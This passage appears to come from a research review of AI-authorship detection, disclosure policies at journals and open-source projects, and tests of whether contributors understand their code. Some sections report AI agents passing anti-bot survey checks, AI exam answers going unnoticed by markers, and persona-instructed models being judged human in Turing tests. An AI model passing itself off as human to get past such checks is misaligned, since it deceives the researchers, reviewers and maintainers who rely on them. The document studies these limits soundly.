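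One member of the team works for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but work by others also supports low error rates on clear cases. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on newly generated AI ones, though a sample of 200 is too small to rule out a false-rejection rate of about 1 per cent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists similar claims from vendors, who advertise accuracies from 99.39 to 99.98 per cent.

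Detectors are less consistent on newspaper text, where nobody has confirmed the author. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. The two disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram chose AI and GPTZero chose human. One detector must have been wrong each time, but the comparison does not show which one.

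Mixed authorship is harder to identify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best models in Desai and colleagues' test correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 77 to 81 per cent of a smaller sample. Part of the difficulty is deciding which texts count as AI-written. The test counted any text that had passed through a model, but in the most lightly edited version of one collection the model had changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because it applies its AI-assisted label only after a certain amount of editing.

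This is a serious problem for rules that allow AI to polish a text but not to write it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as proof of AI use raised its false-rejection rate about tenfold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested both detectors on reviews and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

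Models that recognise AI prose can also identify individual human writers. Without a list of candidates or web access, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never been made public. A journal that uses such a model to check anonymous reviews for AI may learn who wrote them.

### Errors against non-native writers

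*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven AI detectors on essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. AI text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

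Turnitin later reported that its detector made significantly more mistakes on non-native writers' texts only when they were shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This does little to reassure open-source projects, where descriptions and comments are often much shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both detectors and people mistake autistic writing for AI.

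Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. Their data came from a professional editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, which they could safely treat as human-written, false-rejection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Four detectors that relied on simple statistics about word choice flagged almost all of these manuscripts, while Binoculars, a newer detector that compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none.

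The researchers also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had edited. Editing raised the false-rejection rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25 to 32 per cent and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17 to 8 per cent. The author and content were the same, so these detectors were responding partly to style. Park and colleagues did not test commercial products such as Pangram. Their results show that AI detectors have no typical error rate, and that a project which picks a free one without testing it could accuse every non-native contributor.

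The direction of the error also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English result. A correction designed for English could therefore be useless or harmful in a project that uses another language.

In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where developers announce open-source projects, stopped trying to tell human work from agent work and banned any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators told people who do not speak English to "find a different community", because they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated". The rule is certain to falsely reject such people,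 including developers who wrote every line of a program by hand and used AI only to translate the announcement.

The moderators were right that the words of a translated post come from a machine either way, but Desai and colleagues found that leading models can often tell whether the ideas do too. When a text expressed human ideas in AI prose, six models correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 96 to 99 per cent of cases. They also wrongly credited a person with the ideas in roughly a tenth of the texts written entirely by AI. The texts were not translated software announcements, so these figures may not apply to the forum.

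Other parts of the new rules excluded people for reasons unrelated to AI or language. Projects had to be at least a year old and have about three contributors, which disqualified a package that one person had maintained without AI for nine years. When someone asked how moderators would distinguish mostly AI-written projects from those that used a model only to check for bugs, the moderator who had announced the rules replied that there was "no 'objective' way to implement this policy".

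A fellow moderator publicly objected to the language rule and then left the team. On 26 October, two days after the announcement, the forum promised adjustments, but *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that developers still had no settled rule the next day.

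## Disclosure rules at journals and in open projects

Journals and projects that cannot recognise AI work by reading it can ask authors to disclose it. Since 2023, many journals have required authors to declare AI use, so researchers can now compare these declarations with detector results.

### What journals and conferences require

Two bodies that advise journals on ethics, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), set the pattern for journals' AI rules in 2023. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that both excluded AI systems from authorship and told researchers to declare any use of them. The bar on authorship is about responsibility. The *Journal of Numerical Mathematics*, for example, refuses AI-generated papers "primarily because such tools cannot take responsibility for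 the submitted work".

Most leading journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI in writing. He and Bu classified the rules of 5,114 highly cited journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no rule on AI use in writing, and 27 prohibited it. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. Only two journals in the January count allowed AI without requiring disclosure. One of them, a journal of health professions education, explained that its editors could not screen for AI consistently. Among 97 neurology journals that mention AI in their guidelines, all prohibit listing AI as an author and 96 require disclosure, according to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*.

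Journals differ on where authors should disclose AI use. According to Nair, who writes for the editing company Enago, ICMJE asks authors to mention help with writing in the acknowledgments and help with data in the methods section. Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, asks for a separate section before the references. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* now includes AI agents among the tools that help researchers survey the literature.

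Journals also differ on which uses of AI authors need not disclose. The Lancet journals exempt basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, according to Manusights' *Lancet Oncology AI policy*. Nair writes that the publisher SAGE goes further and exempts AI that refines an author's own text. The science communication journal JCOM exempts routine editing and translation in its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Authors who used AI only for those tasks must write, "No AI-based tools have been used in preparing this manuscript". A paper that a model translated in full would therefore carry the same statement as one written without AI.

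Computer science researchers publish much of their work at conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading conferences and found disclosure rules at 35. Most of these rules draw on the policies of four professional societies. Twenty-one conferences cite the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which permits AI-generated content if authors disclose it fully and advises anyone in doubt to "err on the side of caution". Two of the other societies ask authors to disclose any AI use but give little further guidance. None of the four specifies which details a disclosure must contain. Each has revised its policy between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in small ways, while AI tools have changed greatly.

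At least one conference has reversed the usual rule on authorship. The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which Stanford hosted in 2025, required authors to list an AI as first author.

### How many authors disclose

He and Bu's study produced the figure that news reports quote most often. They searched 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards for the names of AI tools and for phrases about using them. A language model then judged whether each passage disclosed AI help with the writing. Only 76 papers, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed such help.

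That figure is too low to describe current practice. More than half of the papers dated from 2023, when almost nobody disclosed, and only 4,513 from 2025. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43 per cent. The sample also included only papers that He and Bu could download, so it heavily overrepresented open-access journals.

In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals, and weighted the sample to match the literature. No article from before 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing, and only one from 2023 did. The share of articles disclosing such help rose to 1.1 per cent in 2024 and 3.7 per cent in 2025. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with disclosures. Its disclosure rate in 2025 was 7.0 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent at the open-access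 publisher MDPI and zero at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar attributes the difference to Elsevier's request for a separate declaration. These figures are a lower bound because the search recognised only three standard forms of statement.

Medical publishers have studied how often authors declare AI use in submissions to their journals. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors to answer a question about AI since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 of the network's journals declared AI use. The BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found a rate of 5.7 per cent among 25,114 submissions to 49 of the group's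 journals.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, instead searched the acknowledgments of articles in one of the American journals, *JAMA Network Open*. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) covers medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined working papers, which economists circulate before formal publication.

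The highest disclosure rates come from two computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to extract disclosures from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and papers accepted at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

| Papers | Source | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers in many fields | He and Bu | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
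| *JAMA Network Open* articles | Wolfrath and colleagues | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | Perlis and colleagues | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| medRxiv preprints | *Em-ergence of the em-dash* | 2025 | 3.6% |
| Engineering articles | Cokyasar | 2025 | 3.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | AlFayyad and colleagues | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
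| Economics working papers | Fourie | July to October 2026 | About 20% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 2026 | 64% |

Differences in AI use explain some of this range. People who study language models probably use them more than doctors do, and use grew between 2023 and 2026. The way an editor asks for disclosure also seems to matter. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and Elsevier asks for something similar.

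Two of the studies cover *JAMA Network Open*. When the journal asked authors about AI use at submission, they declared it in 4.1 per cent of manuscripts. Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 15 of 7,251 published articles. Their count started earlier and left out uses such as coding, so the figures are not directly comparable. But some declarations made to editors may also never be published.

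### Detected use and declared use

Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a commercial detector on the same 7,251 articles. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10 per cent AI-generated text, and only six of those disclosed any AI help.

*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that an AI-text detector flagged 23 per cent of abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's journals in 2024. False alarms can't explain much of this, since the detector had flagged only 0.22 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT. The publisher required authors to disclose their use of AI, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a *Nature* report cited in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

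He and Bu divide their estimate of AI content by the disclosure rate and conclude that in early 2025 only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. But their estimate describes the vocabulary of a whole group of abstracts, and they acknowledge that it cannot separate permitted polishing from text that a model wrote. The ratio therefore does not show how many authors broke a rule or were hiding something.

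In Fourie's economics papers, disclosures of AI use and detector flags overlapped little. About one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were also flagged, and about one in eight flagged papers disclosed it. That overlap is not much more than chance would produce. About four in five disclosures mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose of an introduction. A flagged paper may have used AI only for language editing that its author saw no need to mention.

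Fourie's own paper discloses all these kinds of help. According to its first footnote, Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Anthropic's Claude Fable edited it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. A detector run on the paper's text might flag the drafting or the editing, but it could not detect the help with the code.

Detected AI use would therefore differ from declared use even if every author obeyed the rules, and some do not. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17 per cent of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47 per cent said they would be willing to.

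### The cost of being honest

An author who has used AI has to weigh the cost of admitting it against the risk of concealing it. Let d be the loss the author expects from disclosing, q the chance that the journal discovers an undisclosed use, and s the penalty if it does. Staying silent pays whenever

q × s < d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by five percentage points, and that an author caught concealing it would lose two accepted papers. Concealment then gives an author more accepted papers on average if the chance of discovery is below 2.5 per cent (0.05 divided by 2). Authors who disclose anyway lose one acceptance in every 20 submissions, while competitors who conceal the same use lose almost nothing, so the rule burdens the people who follow it. The argument fails if disclosure doesn't lower a paper's chances.

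Experiments on disclosing AI use seem to conflict at first. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites one by Li and colleagues in which disclosing AI help lowered a manuscript's average rating and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were strongest when the AI had generated content rather than made minor edits. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe another, by Akpinar and colleagues, in which readers speculated about who had written an abstract if it had no disclosure. Disclosure settled their suspicions and increased their trust. They rated abstracts that a person wrote and an AI edited as the clearest, and fully AI-written ones lowest for both quality and trust.

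In both experiments, disclosing light AI editing did less harm than disclosing that an AI had produced the content. If reviewers behave the same way, authors have the strongest reason not to disclose the uses that editors most need to know about.

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Yet 96.5 per cent of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1 per cent mentioned artificial data. Much of the difference must be because nearly every paper needs editing and few need artificial data.

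Some disclosure statements also contain little information. One appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors, and a detector rated it as AI-generated. According to this statement, the model had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Many of the authors counted in a high disclosure rate like ICLR's may therefore have pasted in a standard paragraph to satisfy the rule.

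Few policies do much to protect authors who disclose AI use from being penalized for it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* compares 15 policy documents from ten publishers and conferences and finds that they define authors' duties well but rarely include guidance for reviewers or editors on treating a disclosure fairly. JCOM assures authors that disclosing will not bias reviewers against them, though this is hard to guarantee. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that authors may fear a penalty whether or not they use AI, since editors might also wonder why someone with important results and awkward English did not use it.

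Disclosure carries a further risk for people who write in a second language. A statement that AI translated or polished the text can reveal that the author is not a native speaker, and reviewers may hold that against the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until they have finished their reviews. They also point out that disclosing in advance helps the author if a detector later flags the paper, because the disclosure is evidence of what the AI did.

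### What the rules can still achieve

Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, set out the usual case for disclosure before arguing that it should not be mandatory. Disclosure stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, helps readers judge specific claims, and lets editors check a paper against their own policy. All three benefits depend on researchers disclosing truthfully, so the incentive problem weakens each one.

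A compulsory disclosure rule can be useful even when some authors lie. *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* argues that concealing AI use can amount to falsification, a recognised category of misconduct. Suppose an editor finds part of a chatbot's reply in a published paper. If the journal had never asked about AI, the author could answer that no rule forbade it. If the author had signed a statement denying any use, the editor could act on the false statement without having to show that the AI had damaged the research.

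The editor still needs evidence beyond a detector's result. *Disclosure is not documentation* reports advice that detectors should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct. Exemptions also make a detector's result harder to interpret. Because JCOM's rule exempts translation, a flag on a translated paper would be consistent with the author's statement that no AI was used. Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* quotes a critic of He and Bu's conclusions who wants publishers to drop the exemption for "light editing" and retract clear cases promptly. Dropping the exemption would make false statements easier to identify, but it would also require many more people, especially non-native writers, to declare a harmless use.

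Supporters also hope that the rules will gradually make disclosure normal. Declarations of AI use at the JAMA Network rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent of manuscripts in under two years, and those on medRxiv rose almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. Policies may be moving some researchers towards openness, according to He and Bu. But AI use also grew over the same period, so the share of users who disclose it may not have changed.

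Evidence that the rules restrain AI use is weaker still. He and Bu found that signs of AI in abstracts grew about as fast at journals with a policy as at those without one. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted some papers as subject to rules that did not yet exist. The cancer research journals had a stricter rule that forbade reviewers to use AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections of AI in reviews fell in the last quarter of 2023, when the ban began, and then started rising again.

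### Disclosure in code

Open projects take much the same position on AI use as journals. Programmers can record AI use in the commit itself by adding a line called a trailer to the end of its message. The Linux kernel project uses the trailer "Assisted-by", followed by the names of the agent software and the model. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, recommends the same form in its guide to AI tools. It also tells contributors not to let a model list itself as a co-author, because a model is neither an author nor a copyright holder. An AI must also never add the line "Signed-off-by", which contributors use to make a legal declaration about the code.

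According to the guide, naming the model that wrote the code lets a reviewer check the code with a model from a different company, which may catch mistakes that the first would miss in its own work.

Projects disagree about whether and where contributors should disclose AI use. The maintainers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, forbid AI trailers and want the disclosure in the pull request description. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can adopt, forbids disclosure notes. Contributors may use any tools they like in private, but they must write every description and comment themselves and be able to explain each line of code. The template also lets maintainers close a submission on suspicion alone and allows software to automatically close one that mentions AI. A contributor can therefore be rejected at one project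 for including a disclosure that another requires.

Coding agents add many trailers without the contributor deciding to include them. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with other text and that Cursor lets them switch it off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A trailer may be missing only because of which version of a program someone had installed.

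A trailer is therefore good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing trailer does little to show that a person worked alone. Horikawa and colleagues want toolmakers to record attribution when the agent makes the commit, because no detector can reliably recover it later. Even a complete record would leave some doubt about who wrote the final code, since people revise what agents produce. In one study Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1 per cent of merged pull requests from Claude Code had needed further changes.

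Contributors disclosed AI use in about 14 per cent of pull requests labelled as AI "slop", a far higher rate than at most journals. But the figure covers only pull requests that maintainers had already singled out, so it can't show how often contributors disclose AI use in general.

The rate also combines projects with very different rules. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers of freqtrade, a cryptocurrency trading program, rejected work because the contributor had not disclosed AI use, while maintainers of Click rejected work under a complete ban on generative AI. Disclosing AI use at Click would therefore have given the maintainers a reason to close the request.

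## Asking contributors to prove they understand their work

Disclosure rules depend on contributors being honest about how they worked. Many open projects also require contributors to show that they understand what they submit, usually by explaining it or answering questions. A maintainer can ask for this without knowing which tools the contributor used. The *AI Usage Policy* of Xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays of data, applies the requirement to all code, including code written by hand.

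Agents can explain code and answer questions too. The requirement may therefore do more to improve contributions than to show who made them.

### What projects accept as proof

Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process* has one of the strictest rules. When AI helped write the code, reviewers may question the contributor about it, and they close the pull request if the contributor cannot give the reason for a change. Contributors must also reply to review comments without AI tools, so the written exchange with the reviewer serves as proof that they understand the work.

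LLVM's maintainers strongly recommend that contributors write their pull request descriptions themselves and cover the motivation, the approach, the expected effect and anything they are unsure about. During review, contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work".

Matplotlib's rule has become harder to check. Under an earlier version of its guide, people who used AI had to make sure they fully understood their changes and could explain them. The current guide also rules out "Solving topics that you wouldn't be able to solve yourself without AI". The pull request form includes questions about why the change is necessary, what problem it solves and why the contributor chose this implementation. Good answers show that contributors can follow the solution, but not that they could have found it without AI, which is usually harder.

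Fedora, a Linux distribution, moved away from requiring contributors to understand their work. Its *Council Policy Proposal* made them responsible for reviewing, testing and understanding everything they submit. The adopted version, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), does not mention understanding. Contributors instead vouch for the quality, licensing and usefulness of their work, which reviewers can partly judge from the work itself.

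Several other projects ask for more than an account of the change. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, Python's main numerical library, requires contributors to understand the existing related code as well. The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, a project for self-driving vehicle software, requires them to be able to explain any part of a contribution without AI. One reason is legal, since contributors personally certify where their code came from and "You cannot certify what you do not understand". Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* gives "I'm not sure. The AI did it." as an example of an answer that reviewers should never hear.

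Kubernetes, LLVM and Matplotlib all accept written proof that contributors understand their work, and none requires a live conversation. Matplotlib's maintainers could talk to a contributor at the project's monthly meeting for newcomers, but attendance is optional and the meeting is meant to help people, not test them.

### Explaining, applying and maintaining

"Understanding" can mean at least three abilities. Suppose a contributor changes a program so that it skips empty files. They may be able to explain the change correctly, by saying that an empty file used to crash the program. They may be able to work out how the change handles a new case, such as a file that contains only spaces. And they may be able to maintain it, such as by repairing the check a year later, when a new file format adds a header and no file is empty any more.

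Projects often want contributors who can maintain their code, but they mostly test whether contributors can explain it. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* requires contributors to know why their code works and be able to maintain it, so that if something breaks, a person understands the cause and can fix it. Nobody can test that when the code is submitted, and a good explanation at that point is evidence of it only if the contributor still remembers the work and is still around when the fault appears.

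The post from madewithlove asserts that the typical contributor sends one patch and disappears, leaving the maintainers to look after it. It argues that understanding code was only ever a proxy for correctness, which tests establish more directly. On this view, someone who tests thoroughly in an unfamiliar language is less dangerous than someone who understands every line and tests nothing. Projects already depend on libraries whose code none of their members has read closely, though the post concedes that libraries have a track record that unknown contributors lack.

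This argument holds up well for small changes with thorough tests, but it is weaker for code that affects security or the program's overall design, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. In the example, a contributor who understands the change is more likely to notice that nobody has tested a file full of spaces.

### From a good explanation to a person who understands

A maintainer who receives a good explanation might reason as follows:

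1. The explanation is correct and fits the change.
2. Nobody could give it without understanding the change.
3. The contributor gave it, and was not passing on someone else's words.
4. Only a person could understand the change this well.
5. Therefore the contributor is a person who understands the change.

Maintainers know their own code, so they can usually tell whether an explanation is correct. But they have to read the code to check, so an explanation adds to the reviewing work and rarely replaces it. The submissions that Metasploit's maintainers complained about looked neat but did nothing their submitters claimed.

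*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out why people who can explain something normally understand it. People misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, which is why exams work. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

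Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that decides, for every possible example x, whether x fits the concept. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S, which they call a keystone, is a valid test for people if every interpretation f that a person might hold satisfies

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

The same questions are a valid test for a language model if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model can be wrong in ways that no person would be, it may answer all of them correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

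### Correct definitions and wrong examples

To measure how often this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misjudged whether an example fitted it in about 28 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It also failed 40 per cent of tasks that involved producing an example and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an alternating rhyme scheme clearly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

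The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often. The post's author doubts that people would do as badly as the models did, but without a human comparison nobody can say how much worse the models were.

All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the strongest models of late 2026. Related studies have produced mixed results. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on a game in which competing firms choose where to locate. Without extra help, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy in 37.0 per cent of cases and acted correctly in 18.5 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini stated it in 29.6 per cent and never acted correctly. Small models can therefore still state a rule without following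 it, though neither of these stated it very often.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on a subject closer to code review. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or swapping words. The models were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most models looked for faults, or even invented them, but Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

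These results suggest that the models are unreliable judges of exact wording, but they don't show that the models would fail a maintainer's questions. A short definition from a standard is often open to reasonable criticism, while a maintainer asks about specific code that the model can read.

Results on applying knowledge to problems have improved a great deal. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that adding irrelevant details to school mathematics problems made models fail much more often. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* re-examined this effect with 2026 models and found it drastically smaller after excluding problems in which the added detail might really change the answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the cases that physics tests had marked as failures and found that errors in the tests accounted for 63 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than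 90 per cent of the corrected problems at least once in four attempts. Unlike many design decisions in software, those problems have a single correct answer, but they still require a model to apply what it knows.

A maintainer might try to expose an agent by asking about new cases instead of accepting an explanation. Suppose the maintainer asks three such questions and closes the request after any wrong answer. An agent that gets each question wrong 40 per cent of the time, as the older models did when producing examples, would fail 78 per cent of interviews (1 − 0.6³). A newer agent that gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time would fail only 14 per cent, while a nervous beginner who gets each one wrong 20 per cent of the time would fail 49 per cent. The 5 and 20 per cent error rates are invented, but they illustrate how a harder test of understanding turns away a larger share of beginners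 than of agents once agents understand code better than beginners do.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that even with the older models, a longer test that required several correct applications as well as a correct definition was only modestly better at predicting a model's later answers.

### Surveys, exams and the Turing test

Survey researchers can no longer rely on a similar check. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice for catching bots was to ask respondents to justify an answer in their own words. A simple program could tick boxes but not write a convincing reason.

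In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself. It gave coherent answers and passed his tests for AI, as well as attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading the questions. In an abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concluded that researchers could no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". Maintainers make a similar assumption when they take a coherent explanation to be a person's work.

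Westwood showed what an agent can do, which is different from showing how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated the danger and confused separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply, and two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents. A study that Prolific funded flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

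Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on both agents and people, including 211 people whom they watched complete the survey in person. Some tests were useless because agents passed them as easily as people did, and others because too many people failed. Five tests distinguished agents from people well. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of these five.

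| Who answered | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Respondents from Prolific | 6.0% |
| Respondents from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks | 41.0% |
| Three commercial agents working alone | 100% |
| One of those agents, Atlas, with a person's help | 66.7% |
| Six agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (of four tests) |

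These results are much better than any detector has achieved on commits. If 5.9 per cent of respondents were unaided agents, about 72 per cent of those flagged would be agents. But the five tests look for differences in how an answer is produced, such as an unnatural typing rhythm, or for knowledge that hardly any person has, and none of them depends on agents understanding less than people. A maintainer on GitHub sees a finished comment with no record of the typing, and could hardly penalise a contributor for unusual expertise.

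The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way. The same cost would be less likely to deter someone who wants a merged change in a famous project.

University markers resemble maintainers more closely, because they are experts judging written answers in their own field. In a blind test published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams under invented students' names. The markers failed to notice 94 per cent of them, and on average gave them higher marks than real students' answers. The answers were written by GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

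A conversation gives the questioner more to work with than a single answer. In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine simultaneously, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that interrogators chose three AI systems with suitable instructions as the human at least half the time. In the earlier version, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of conversations when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such persona, in 21 per cent, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

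The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o suggests that an agent's usual manner may identify it as a machine, as MJ Rathbun's did at Matplotlib, but that an operator can change that manner. The conversations were short, and the interrogators were not maintainers asking about a specific change. An expert with technical questions might be better at detecting agents. But an agent that answers those questions well could pass a test of understanding even if its style is obviously a machine's.

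No published study appears to have put the same review questions to contributors and to agents and asked maintainers to tell the answers apart.

### An agent that answers and a person who passes on its answers

Even a reviewer who could recognise human understanding would need to know who wrote the answer. An agent may reply to review comments by itself, or a person may copy the questions into a chatbot and paste back its answers, and the text can be identical. Kubernetes forbids both, but its reviewers usually see only the text, and a two-sentence reply is too short for most detectors.

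Pasting seems to be common where people answer questions online. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove they used AI, since someone may write an answer elsewhere and paste it in. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the agents was harder to catch when a person helped it, although a flaw in the survey's design may explain part of the drop in detection. They add that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers.

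The difference between the two cases matters to the project because a person who pastes answers could still join a call, learn the code or decide to stop pasting, while a maintainer's explanation to an unattended agent may never reach anyone.

Some people will also study an agent's explanation until they can give it themselves. They then understand the change at least well enough to explain it, which meets Kubernetes' rule even though an agent wrote the code. A perfect test of understanding would accept them and reject people who wrote working code by trial and error but cannot say why it works.

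### Questioning contributors live

A spoken conversation makes it harder for contributors to relay an agent's answers, because they have little time to consult it. The reviewer can follow up on a vague reply at once, ask about a case the description left out, or ask the contributor to change a line while sharing a screen. This should expose many people who have not read what they submitted.

A live conversation is less certain to expose an agent. The interrogators in the Turing tests also talked to the machines live, though by text, and AI can now imitate a voice. Meeting in person would rule out an agent, but few open projects could ask that of a stranger.

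The larger obstacle is maintainers' time. Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on Kubernetes systems, once received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, according to a post published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects. A Kyverno maintainer wrote that "Just seeing this number is discouraging enough". If each request needed a 15-minute conversation, the maintainers would spend five hours talking and would still have to read the code.

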